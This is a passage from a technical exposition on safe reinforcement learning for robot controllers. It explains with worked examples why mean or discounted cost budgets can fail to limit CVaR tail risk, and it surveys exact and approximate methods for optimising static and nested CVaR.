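The same curve shows how a stricter mean budget can raise the tail cost. Suppose a wider detour takes longer and earns less reward, so the best policy within a given budget uses the smallest x that the budget allows. A mean budget of 20 allows x = 0. Lowering it to 18.1 raises x to 0.1 and slightly lowers the tail cost. At a budget of 12.5, x is 0.5 and CVaR_0.1 is 35, and at 10 the policy is B. Tightening the budget from 20 to 10 multiplies the tail cost by five. The effect depends on the task, since Tetteh and Fleming obtained tail-safe walking and running policies by lowering the mean budget.

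A budget can also do harm through the conversion between discounted and undiscounted cost. Lim and Yoo point out that the limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it applies to. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion rule. If the robot may be unsafe in a fraction ρ of N steps, the discounted limit is

ρ(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ),

which is close to ρ/(1 − γ) for long episodes. The rule assumes that unsafe steps occur uniformly over time.

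For d = 25 in 1,000 steps, ρ is 0.025 and the discounted limit is 2.5. Policy A is tail-safe, but its discounted cost of 18.21 is far over this limit. Policy B's discounted cost is 0.042, about one-sixtieth of the limit. If the wider detour earns less reward, as before, an algorithm that met the limit exactly would settle at x ≈ 0.86, where CVaR_0.1 is about 77. The limit of 2.5 correctly converts the budget of 25 when costs are evenly spread, but these policies incur their costs in short bursts, at the start of the episode or just past the middle.

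### What a low mean guarantees

The undiscounted mean does put some limit on the tail. When costs are never negative,

E[C] ≤ CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α.

Both inequalities follow from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over η of η + E[(C − η)^+]/α. For the upper bound, setting η = 0 gives E[C]/α, and the minimum cannot be larger than the value at any particular η. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) use the same step for nonnegative losses in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*. For the lower bound, dividing by α cannot make the expectation smaller, and (C − η)^+ is never less than C − η, so the expression is at least η + E[C − η] = E[C] for every η.

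The bounds are easier to see with the definition of CVaR in *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper about classifiers that fail on minority groups. It defines the CVaR of n recorded losses as their largest possible weighted average when no weight may exceed 1/(αn). With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the cap is 0.1, so the largest average puts all the weight on the ten worst episodes. Equal weights of 1/n are within the cap, so CVaR is at least the mean. Since no weight exceeds 1/(αn), CVaR is at most the mean divided by α.

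Policies A and B are at the two extremes of the ratio of CVaR to mean cost. Under A, every episode costs the same, so CVaR equals the mean. Under B, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for the entire cost, so CVaR_0.1 is ten times the mean. Trained controllers can come very close to B. Tetteh and Fleming report that their own controller had a tail cost of 10.2 times the mean on a task in which the robot pushes a box. The ratio cannot exceed 10, so the excess presumably comes from rounding the mean to 20. Nearly all of the cost must therefore fall in the worst tenth of episodes.

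The lower bound means that a tail-safe policy always has a mean within budget, so replacing a mean constraint with a CVaR constraint at the same d still guarantees that the mean stays within budget. The upper bound means that any policy with a mean of at most αd, here 2.5, is tail-safe.

That guarantee only helps if the robot can reach such a low mean while still doing its task. No policy on the curve from A to B has a mean below 10. If an engineer set the mean budget to 2.5 to protect the tail, the mean would stay over budget and the multiplier λ would keep rising. The growing penalty would push the policy towards B, which has the lowest mean on the curve. The tail-safe policies, with x below about 0.345, all have means above 14.

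For the discounted mean the guarantee is far weaker. The smallest discount weight in an episode of T steps is γ^(T−1), so an episode's total cost is at most its discounted cost divided by γ^(T−1). Combining this with the upper bound gives

CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[discounted cost] / (α γ^(T−1)).

With T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the discounted mean has to be below about 0.0001 to guarantee a CVaR_0.1 of at most 25. This bound is fairly tight, because a policy that is unsafe for the last 25 steps in one episode out of ten has a CVaR_0.1 of exactly 25 and a discounted mean of about 0.00012.

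### How much can optimising the surrogate lose?

A more general bound applies to any surrogate. Write S(π) for the surrogate cost of a policy and J(π) for its evaluated cost, and suppose that they differ by at most δ for every policy. Let π_S be the policy that minimises S and π* the policy that minimises J. Then

J(π_S) ≤ S(π_S) + δ ≤ S(π*) + δ ≤ J(π*) + 2δ.

The outer steps hold because the surrogate and evaluated objectives differ by at most δ, and the middle step holds because no policy has a lower surrogate cost than π_S. The evaluated objective is therefore at most 2δ worse under π_S than it would be if optimised directly.

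Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound that treats errors in the two directions differently. In terms of cost, it says that

J(π_S) − J(π*) ≤ [S(π_S) − J(π*)] + max over π of [J(π) − S(π)].

The last term is the largest amount by which the surrogate understates any policy's cost. A single policy whose cost is badly understated makes this term large, and optimisation is likely to select that policy. Overstated costs do less harm, provided the surrogate is reasonably accurate for at least one good policy.

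On the curve from A to B, let the surrogate S be the discounted mean cost and the true objective J be the undiscounted CVaR. S understates J most at B, by 99.96. The minimum of S is 0.04 and the minimum of J is 19, so the bracket equals 0.04 − 19 = −18.96. The bound is therefore 99.96 − 18.96 = 81. This equals the actual excess CVaR from optimising S, which moves the policy to B, where CVaR is 100, although 19 was achievable.

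Buckman and colleagues studied algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Such algorithms can understate a policy's cost when the data include too few observations of it, so they recommend penalising policies about which the data are uninformative. This penalty does not address discounting, which understates late costs however much data the algorithm has.

In a 1,000-step episode, the understatement can be enormous. A robot that is unsafe in every step has a total cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of 100, so discounting hides 900 units. A lemma in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) gives a similar figure for tasks that never end. If the reward at each step is at most R_max in size, the totals under discount factors γ and γ̂, with γ̂ the smaller, differ for any policy by at most

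R_max(γ − γ̂)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ̂)).

This is R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, and for 0.999 and 0.99 it is again 900.

Averaging over episodes can hide just as much cost. If the robot is unsafe throughout one episode in ten, its CVaR_0.1 is 1,000 and its mean cost is 100. Discounting lowers that mean to 10, so the surrogate is 990 below CVaR_0.1.

If δ = 900 for discounting alone, the 2δ bound allows a loss of up to 1,800. No policy can cost more than 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

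Multiplying discounted cost by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but no constant converts it to total cost for every policy, because the correct multiplier depends on when the costs occur. Multiplying by 10 gives the right total for a robot that is always unsafe. But a robot that is unsafe for only the first 69 steps has a discounted cost of about 50, and so does a robot that is safe for those steps and unsafe for the remaining 931. Any rescaling gives these two robots about the same total, so it is wrong by roughly 430 units or more for at least one of them.

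The bound is more useful for errors in the cost function. *FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025) considers trading policies trained with an inaccurate estimate of transaction costs. If the estimate is wrong by at most δ at each step, the best policy under the estimate loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in discounted value, or 200δ at γ = 0.99. For an undiscounted 1,000-step episode, the same reasoning gives 2,000δ. An engineer can make this loss small by estimating costs accurately. Discounting, by contrast, is equivalent to an error of nearly 1 on every unsafe step in the second half of the episode, because the weights there are below 0.01.

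### When the surrogate is harmless

Discounting has little effect on short episodes. At γ = 0.99, it can remove at most 1.8 units of cost from a 20-step episode and 36.6 from a 100-step episode. The bound on the loss from discounting, 2δ, stays within 25 at this γ only if episodes last no more than 54 steps. For 1,000-step episodes, the same bound requires a γ of about 0.999975, which would bring back most of the difficulty of training an undiscounted critic.

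*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) relies on short horizons in this way. It approximates a limit on cumulative cost with a discounted constraint, using what it describes as a heuristic argument that the approximation is good when the horizon is modest and γ is close to 1. However, even with short episodes, B could have a lower mean than A and a much higher CVaR if B's bad episodes went wrong within the first few steps.

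Discounting is also harmless when costs are spread evenly over time, even in long episodes. If unsafe steps are evenly spread within every episode, discounted cost is about a tenth of total cost at γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000. Dividing every episode's cost by ten also divides CVaR by ten, so discounted and undiscounted CVaR rank policies in the same order, and the conversion rule in *Feasible Actor-Critic* is accurate. The ranking also stays the same with uneven costs, as long as every episode, under every policy in the comparison, has the same pattern of costs over time.

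Some evidence suggests that navigation tasks come fairly close to this. Tetteh and Fleming ran one trained policy per task for 40 episodes and plotted how cost accumulated. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations built up over substantial parts of the run rather than in a single late burst. In such tasks, averaging may distort the ranking more than discounting does. But a plot of one finished policy cannot show whether the timing of costs shifted during training, and such a shift distinguishes A from B.

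Averaging is harmless when the tail moves with the mean, and stochastic dominance guarantees that it does. Policy 1 dominates policy 2 if, for every threshold, policy 1's cost exceeds that threshold no more often than policy 2's does. Its mean, VaR and CVaR are then all at least as low, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves for payoffs. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the mean and the CVaR can rank them differently. B exceeds a cost of 0 in only 10 per cent of episodes, against 100 per cent for A, but B exceeds a cost of 50 in 10 per cent of episodes and A never does.

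The tail also moves with the mean if the distribution of costs changes only in scale. For example, if episodic cost followed an exponential distribution, CVaR_0.1 would be 3.3 times the mean, and a mean budget of 7.5 would keep CVaR_0.1 just under 25. An engineer could measure the ratio of CVaR_0.1 to the mean on an early policy and set the mean budget accordingly. The budget would limit CVaR_0.1 only if the ratio stayed the same during training, but the ratio rises from 1 to 10 along the curve from A to B.

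## Does putting CVaR into the training objective close the gap?

Training on CVaR closes the gap only if the algorithm uses the CVaR of the whole episode's undiscounted cost. This is difficult because critics learn one step at a time, and CVaR cannot be broken into steps the way a mean can. Many algorithms instead apply CVaR separately in each state, which optimises a different objective. An exact method exists, but its policy has to track the cost so far, which makes learning harder.

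### CVaR does not add up over steps

A critic learns recursively, building each prediction on its prediction for the next state. Solving a task backwards this way is called dynamic programming. It works for means because the mean of a total is the sum of the means at each step.

Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each costing 10 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, and let α = 0.5. The total cost is 0 in a quarter of episodes, 10 in half and 20 in a quarter, so the mean is 10. The worst half of episodes consists of all those that cost 20 and an equal number that cost 10, so the static CVaR is 15.

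Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step. The worst half of the second step's outcomes costs 10, whatever happened in the first step. Adding this 10 to the first step's cost gives either 10 or 20, with equal probability. The worst half of those totals is 20, so the nested CVaR is 20, although only the worst quarter of episodes cost that much.

The difference grows with the number of steps. With 100 such steps, the mean is 500 and the static CVaR is about 540, but the nested CVaR is 1,000, as if every step went wrong. If a robot has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of being unsafe at each of 1,000 steps, the mean number of unsafe steps is 25 and the static CVaR_0.1 is about 34. The nested CVaR_0.1 is 250, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each step contains the entire 2.5 per cent, so each step's CVaR is 0.25.

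Nested CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR. Suppose 90 per cent of episodes pass through a state with a 5 per cent chance of a cost of 100, and the rest pass through a state that always costs 50. At α = 0.1 the CVaR in either state is 50, so the nested CVaR is 50. But over all episodes, 4.5 per cent cost 100 and 10 per cent cost 50, so the static CVaR, which is the average over the worst tenth, is 72.5. Keeping nested CVaR within a budget therefore does not guarantee that static CVaR is within it.

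The nested value depends on when chance events happen as well as on the final costs. In the two-step example, nested CVaR would have been 15 if a single draw had determined the total cost, with the same probabilities of 0, 10 and 20. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff in which nesting restores a recursion over states but gives up law invariance, the property that the value depends only on the distribution of the total cost.

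CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four standard conditions on how risk responds when costs grow, shift, scale or mix. It is also law-invariant, because it depends only on the distribution of costs. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) report that a law-invariant coherent measure can be composed from step-by-step measures of the same kind only if it is the mean or the worst case. These are the two extremes of CVaR, so CVaR at any level between them cannot be composed this way.

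### A plan the agent would abandon

The best plan for static CVaR may seem suboptimal partway through. Gagne and Dayan (2021) show this in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* with a small decision tree. The costs given here are 2 minus their payoffs. An agent starts in state A. With probability 0.9 the episode ends at no cost, and otherwise the agent moves to state B. There it can go right for a certain cost of 2, or left for a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

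| Choice in B | CVaR_0.1 seen from A | CVaR_0.1 seen from B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.3 | 4 |
| Right | 2 | 2 |

From A, the better plan is to go left in B, but an agent that reaches B and applies CVaR_0.1 again will go right. This time inconsistency arises because the episodes that reach B make up the entire worst tenth of all episodes. From A, all outcomes in B count equally, so the plan depends on the mean cost there, which is 1.3 for left and 2 for right. An agent that starts afresh in B considers only the worst tenth of the episodes that reach B.

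The agent would stick to its plan if it changed α from 0.1 to 1 when it reached B. According to *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), static CVaR is generally consistent with later CVaRs whose α varies in this way, subject to technical conditions, but the right sequence of α values is hard to derive.

Gagne and Dayan also computed optimal policies for a grid in which an agent starts at the top left. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling off the bottom loses 15. Any move may knock the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the agent that keeps to its original plan heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row. An agent that applies the same α afresh in each state also starts out to the right, but turns back after being knocked down. The agent that minimises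 nested risk heads for the left exit from the start.

### Why the policy may need to remember its costs

In the decision tree, the agent could tell from its location how the episode had gone, but usually it cannot. In a constructed example with α = 0.5, a robot reaches a doorway having incurred a cost of either 0 or 20, with equal probability. It can then take a safe route, which adds 10, or a gamble, which adds 0 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3.

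If the robot always takes the safe route, the total is 10 or 30 and the CVaR is 30. If it always gambles, the CVaR is 32. The best policy takes the safe route after a clean start and gambles after a costly one. Its total is 10 in half of the episodes, 20 in 35 per cent and 50 in 15 per cent, so its CVaR is 29. No policy that ignores the earlier cost can achieve a CVaR below 30, even if it chooses between the routes at random.

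After a costly start, the episode is already in the worst half, so only the average further cost matters, and the gamble's is lower. After a clean start, the safe route keeps the episode out of the worst half. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, describe the same pattern, in which good luck makes the policy more cautious. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, seem to say the opposite, that an agent can take more risk once it has done well. Both can be true, because caution after a good start helps only if a bad outcome could still push the episode into the tail.

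### Choosing the lowest CVaR in each state

A common way to add CVaR to an algorithm is to train a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost instead of its mean. The algorithm then computes the CVaR of each action's future cost and picks the action with the lowest value. If the critic is accurate and undiscounted, this gives the right answer for a single decision at the start of an episode, such as the earlier choice between routes A and B, but it may not when the episode includes later decisions.

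Lim and Malik proved that this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. Their proof uses a separate example for each. The numbers below satisfy their conditions, with rewards converted to costs and α = 0.1.

In one task, the controller chooses at the start between a certain cost of 95 and a two-stage gamble. Each stage goes wrong with probability 0.2, and the gamble costs 100 if both go wrong and nothing otherwise. It costs 100 in 4 per cent of episodes, so its static CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 40. Its nested CVaR is 100, because the 20 per cent chance of going wrong at each stage covers the whole worst tenth of outcomes at that stage. The nested optimum is therefore to accept the cost of 95, but the rule selects the gamble because 40 is less than 95.

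In the other task, the first stage is unavoidable, and the controller makes a choice only if that stage goes wrong. At that point, gambling on the second stage has a CVaR of 100, against 95 for the certain cost, so the rule selects the certain cost. As a result, 20 per cent of episodes cost 95. The static CVaR, measured from the start of the episode, is therefore 95, whereas always gambling would give 40. The best policy here needs no memory, so the failure comes entirely from applying α = 0.1 again partway through the episode.

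Moghimi and Ku note that several risk-sensitive actor-critic methods replace the critic's mean with a risk measure at every step. The objection to this approach applies even if the critic predicts every distribution perfectly, and errors in estimating the tail are an additional problem.

Lim and Malik's fix keeps the distributional critic but changes how the algorithm selects actions. At the start, the algorithm picks the action with the lowest CVaR and records the VaR of its predicted cost as a threshold. It then subtracts each cost from the threshold during the episode and picks the action whose predicted cost has the smallest expected excess over what remains. If the best policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and the critic holds the correct distributions for it, the procedure recovers that policy. It is not known whether training reliably reaches those distributions.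 Because the critic stores only one distribution per state and action, it cannot in general represent a policy whose actions depend on past costs.

### A recursion that is exact only for a fixed policy

Other researchers looked for a correct recursion by letting the risk level α change from step to step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed the best-known algorithm of this kind in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). An exact method already existed, but it tracked accumulated cost, which can take a very wide range of values. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can divide that range into a manageable grid.

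Their algorithm treats CVaR as the largest weighted average of episode costs, with the weights set by an adversary who can make any episode up to 1/α times as likely. The adversary can do this one step at a time, by multiplying the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′). The risk level that remains in s′ is then αξ(s′). For a fixed policy with future cost Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′).

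At α = 0.5, for example, an adversary that doubles the probability of a state raises the CVaR level there to 1. This uses up its budget, so only the mean cost matters from that state on.

Chow and colleagues took this formula, which evaluates a given policy, from Pflug and Pichler. To find the best policy, they inserted a minimum over actions at every state and risk level. They stated that the result was optimal and that a single run would produce the best policy for every α. They also described their method as the first algorithm for this problem with error guarantees. Many later papers adopted it.

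*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes the optimality claim with a task that has one decision. The costs given here are 100 minus the paper's rewards. An episode starts in state s_1 or s_2 with equal probability. In s_2 the cost is 90. In s_1 the controller chooses between action a_1, which costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and action a_2, which always costs 100. The risk level is α = 0.5.

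Let w be the share of the total weight that the adversary gives to s_1. The rest goes to s_2, and the risk level in s_1 also equals w.

| Weight w on s_1 | Weighted cost with a_1 | Weighted cost with a_2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Highest over all w | 114 | 100 | 96 |

The CVaR of a policy is the highest value in its column, which is 114 for a_1 and 100 for a_2. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 100, but the recursion returns 96, the highest value in the last column.

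In the real problem, the controller chooses an action and the adversary then picks the worst weights for it. The recursion reverses this order by choosing the best action separately for each risk level, after the adversary has set w. It switches to a_1 if the adversary puts all the weight on s_1, and back to a_2 at w = 0.4. No real controller can do this, because the weights exist only in the calculation and a robot in s_1 has to take either a_1 or a_2.

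Choosing the action after seeing the weights can only help, so the recursion never overstates the optimal cost but may understate it. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error. The recursion is exact for a fixed policy because there is no action to choose. Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers missed the problem for this reason. They also show that a similar recursion works for optimising VaR.

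*On dynamic program decompositions of static risk measures* (2023), an early version of the paper, thanks Yinlam Chow, first author of the 2015 paper, for mentioning that such a gap might exist. By then the 2015 paper had 280 citations. The published version lists several later algorithms whose claims of optimality fail for the same reason, and says the problem also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

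Godbout and Durand traced the failure to how the recursion evaluates the policies it produces. Each policy is a table that gives an action for every combination of state and risk level. They define the CVaR evaluation gap as the difference between the value the recursion assigns to a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. When CVaR is measured on cost, the actual CVaR is never lower than the assigned value.

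They work through a version of the counterexample with a third action. At α = 0.5, the recursion produces a table that prescribes a_1 in s_1 when the risk level is above 0.5, and a_2 otherwise. The recursion's worst case leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the risk level in s_1 stays at 0.5 and the controller takes a_2. The true worst half of this controller's episodes consists of all the episodes that pass through s_1, which corresponds to a risk level of 1. But the table prescribes a_1 at that level, so the recursion evaluates the wrong action for the true worst case and never finds the high cost.

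Godbout and Durand proved that the gap is zero if and only if some assignment of risk levels along every episode both reproduces a true worst case and matches the actions in the table. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets this condition, which is another way to see why evaluating such a policy is exact.

The same example shows that no single table works for every α. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a risk level of 0.5 at s_1, but the best actions there are a_2, a_3 and a_1 respectively. A table with one entry for s_1 at level 0.5 cannot give all three actions, whichever algorithm fills it in.

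### Tracking the cost so far

The exact method goes back to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, start from the fact that both CVaR and the search for a policy are minimisations:

min over π of CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × min over π of E[(C − η)^+] }.

Swapping two minimisations doesn't change the answer, but swapping a minimum with a maximum, as Chow and colleagues did, can. For a fixed threshold η, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation, so dynamic programming applies if the policy takes the remaining threshold, s, as an input. This starts at η, and a step with cost c changes it from s to s − c, or to (s − c)/γ with discounting.

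Bäuerle and Ott proved that the policy needs only the current state and the allowance, plus the time step if the episode has a fixed length. Under mild conditions on the task, a best policy and threshold exist.

In the doorway example, the method gives the following results.

| η | Best choice after a cost of 0 | Best choice after a cost of 20 | η + E[(C − η)^+]/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | Gamble | 38 |
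| 10 | Safe | Gamble | 29 |
| 20 | Safe | Gamble | 29 |
| 30 | Safe or gamble | Safe | 30 |

At η = 20, a robot with a clean start has an allowance of 20. The safe route stays within it, while the gamble exceeds it by 3 on average. A robot that has already incurred a cost of 20 has no allowance left, so all further cost counts, and the gamble's average of 9 is lower than the safe route's 10. Minimizing over η gives 29, which is the CVaR of the best policy.

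Bäuerle and Ott point out that this policy is time-consistent in the sense that the rest of the plan stays optimal as the episode goes on, provided the controller keeps updating the threshold instead of applying α again.

In the constrained problem, an engineer can also use this formula, η + E[(C − η)^+]/α, in place of the mean cost J_C in the Lagrangian. The multiplier λ then rises when the estimated tail cost exceeds the budget. For policy B from the earlier example, λ would rise instead of falling.

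### What the extra input costs

In the goal task, the undiscounted cost is a whole number between 0 and 1,000. Once the allowance reaches zero, the policy only has to minimise expected further cost, however far over the threshold it is, so at most about a thousand values of the allowance matter. Tracking them makes a table about a thousand times larger but adds only one input to a neural network. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) formalises this added computation for a class of tasks with non-negative costs that end on reaching a goal. The optimal CVaR is computable in pseudo-polynomial time, so the work can grow with the size of the costs themselves and not just with the number of digits needed to write them down.

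Discounting makes the allowance harder to track, because dividing by γ at each step turns whole numbers into fractions and makes the allowance continuous. Learning is also harder because the only cost signal in the original formulation is the final excess over the threshold, so a robot gets no feedback until the episode ends. Lim and Malik add that an algorithm may have to experience the same transition many times under different thresholds.

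In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem in discounted tasks that never end. The original recursion's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, so a critic with bounded outputs could settle on predicting no excess cost.

They fix both problems by spreading the final excess over the steps that cause it. Without discounting, their change amounts to charging

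(c_t − s_t)^+ − (−s_t)^+

at step t. This is zero while the allowance covers the cost, and equals the full cost once the allowance has run out. If a step uses up the last of the allowance, the charge is the part that exceeds it. Over an episode the charges add up to (C − η)^+, so the objective is unchanged, but the algorithm now gets a signal as soon as costs start to matter. With discounting, Muni and colleagues proved that the new recursion has a single bounded solution, the correct one, and that repeated updates converge to it.

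Their learning algorithm can also use one observed transition to update the predictions for every possible allowance, because the allowance changes in a known way. Searching for the best η takes little compute, so an engineer can repeat it for every α after a single run. Chow and colleagues had wanted their risk-level table to cover every α from a single run too.

Rounding the allowance to a grid with spacing Δ changes the resulting CVaR by at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), which is 990Δ at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. Guaranteeing an error below 1 would require a spacing of about 0.001, although a much coarser grid may be enough in practice. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 grid values in their main experiment, where a robot crosses a map with craters. At small α, their policies had a better CVaR than the policy trained on the mean. They tested only small tasks that fit in a table and left neural networks to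 future work.

Other recent methods change different parts of the problem:

- Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the running total to general discount schedules for tasks of known length, with a grid search over its starting value. Their conditions allow no discounting at all, so the training objective can match an undiscounted CVaR exactly. The policy then needs the time step as an input.
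- Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, recast objectives that depend on the whole distribution of accumulated reward as a larger dynamic program. Muni and colleagues say that this method still has the delayed signal of the 2011 formulation.
- Kim and Min (2026), as Muni and colleagues describe their work, learn two functions, one for the size of the tail and one for its probability. Their method needs a fixed episode length.

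An algorithm can also skip the recursion and estimate a gradient from complete episodes. The static benchmark in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* does this for a financial hedging problem, adjusting η along with the network's parameters. Its surrogate is a sample estimate of static CVaR itself. An algorithm using the policy-gradient method described earlier would weight each episode by (C − η)^+/α, so at α = 0.1 only about one episode in ten would contribute. According to Muni and colleagues, most methods of this type consider only policies that ignore the cost so far. In the doorway example, such a method could not get below 30.

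### Choosing nested CVaR on purpose

Some researchers prefer nested risk measures as the objective. Ruszczyński, in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), introduced a class of such measures and derived dynamic programming equations for them. The usual reasons for this preference, according to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), are that risk assessments at different times agree and that recursions like those for the mean are available. The paper also warns that "dynamic" and "nested" are often used as synonyms, although a dynamic risk measure need not be nested or time-consistent.

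A nested objective is attractive for safety in practice because its protection does not depend on what happened earlier. Under static CVaR, a robot that has used up its allowance minimises only its average further cost and stops giving extra weight to rare disasters. That behaviour makes sense if one owner bears the total cost of an episode, but it is harder to defend if the people near the robot late in the run are not the people it endangered at the start.

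Nested CVaR may also account for simulator error better than static CVaR does if the simulator could be wrong in every state at once. Chow and colleagues proved that static CVaR equals the expected cost when an adversary alters the transition probabilities under a budget for the whole episode. They cite an earlier result by Osogami that nested risk corresponds to an adversary whose budget is renewed at every step.

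The renewed budget can also produce excessive caution. Gagne and Dayan extended their decision tree with a chain of four one-in-ten events that must all happen for the agent to incur a cost of 7, a 1 in 10,000 chance. At α = 0.1, each event makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes at its step, so the nested CVaR of setting out is 7. The agent therefore prefers a guaranteed cost of 6, although the static CVaR of setting out is only about 2.

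Part of this caution comes from using the same α for both measures. For the robot with an independent 2.5 per cent chance of being unsafe at each step, nested CVaR at α = 0.74 is about 34, the same as static CVaR at α = 0.1. So a designer who wants nested risk should choose an α much closer to 1 for long episodes. There is no general conversion between the two measures, because they can rank policies differently.

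Nested CVaR is also harder to check. An examiner can estimate static CVaR from just the total cost of each test episode, without knowing how the controller works. Nested CVaR depends on the distribution of outcomes from every state along the way, and a hundred ordinary test runs may visit most of those states only once. An examiner would need to restart the simulator many times from the same states, or rely on a learned model.

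## How reliable are learned estimates of the tail?

A training algorithm that targets the CVaR of whole-episode cost must estimate it from limited data. Estimates from sampled episodes are noisy because they use only the few worst episodes. Critics and fitted tail formulas use more of the data, but most are approximations that can badly understate the tail. One formula, based on the mean and standard deviation, gives an upper bound on CVaR for any distribution if both are correct.

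### The gradient from the worst episodes

The gradient follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over η of η + E[(C − η)^+]/α. A change in the policy parameters θ shifts the distribution of costs and also the best η. The shift in η has no first-order effect, because the expression is flat in η at its minimum. The algorithm can therefore hold η at VaR_α and treat (C − VaR_α)^+ as a number computed from a whole episode. The log-probability method then gives

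∇CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) E[ (C − VaR_α)^+ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ],

assuming that costs vary continuously around VaR_α. With N sampled episodes, the estimate is

(1/(αN)) Σ_i (C_i − q̂)^+ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t}),

where q̂ is the VaR of the sample. Any episode that costs no more than q̂ has a weight of zero, so only the worst αN episodes contribute. With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, that is two episodes.

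The noise grows as the tail gets smaller. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) bounds the mean squared error of an idealised version of this estimate by a constant divided by αN. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the variance relative to the squared size of the gradient actually grows at this rate. Moving from the worst tenth of episodes to the worst hundredth therefore takes about ten times as many episodes for the same relative noise.

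Tied costs make the problem worse. Policy B from the earlier example costs 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 100 in the rest. About 12 per cent of 20-episode batches contain no bad episode, so every weight is zero. Another 32 per cent contain three or more, which raises q̂ to 100 and again makes every weight zero. In total, 44 per cent of batches give no gradient.

More data would not always help. If a policy's cost were 100 in 20 per cent of episodes, its CVaR_0.1 would be 100, and it would still be 100 if that share fell to 15 per cent, so the true gradient is zero in that range.

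Estimates from small batches also understate the tail. The average of the two highest costs in a batch from policy B is 0 if the batch contains no bad episodes, 50 if it contains one, and 100 if it contains two or more. Its expected value is 74, although the true CVaR_0.1 is 100. Updating the multiplier λ with this estimate would, on average, use too low a tail cost.

### Blindness to success

The sampled gradient gives good episodes zero weight. If a robot happens to find a clean route, the update does not directly make the actions in that episode more likely. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) attributes the name "blindness to success" for this effect to Greenberg and colleagues (2022).

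This can stop learning altogether, as in a maze task from *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each step has a reward of −1, and the goal has a reward of 10. The shortest route crosses a square with a very noisy reward, and a longer route avoids it. An untrained policy seldom reaches the goal or the noisy square, so its worst episodes all have the same return, which gives them zero weight and leaves the policy with nothing to learn from.

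Greenberg and colleagues proposed starting with α close to 1, so that most episodes count, and gradually lowering it. They also proposed sampling more high-risk scenarios, but Luo and colleagues point out that this requires control over the environment's random events. Luo and colleagues instead mix two policies, with a learned weight for each state. One policy learns to maximise average return from all stored episodes, and the other learns from the CVaR gradient. The mixture suits tasks that require caution in only a few states.

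Luo and Delage use a different property of CVaR, which is that CVaR_α is the average of VaR_β over all β between 0 and α. They write the objective as

(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (the average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α).

Both terms have the same value, so the objective is unchanged for any weight ω between 0 and 1. But the algorithm can estimate the gradient of the CVaR term from the worst episodes and the gradient of the VaR term with a critic. It can use a critic for VaR because VaR has a valid step-by-step recursion, as Hau and colleagues showed.

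The critic predicts quantiles of the future total from each state. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a random β between 0 and α and looks up the corresponding quantile. After each step, it subtracts the total accumulated so far from that quantile and finds the level at which the new state's predicted quantile matches the remainder. It then scores the action by comparing the outcome of the step with the prediction at that level. This lets every step contribute to the update, including steps from episodes that turn out well.

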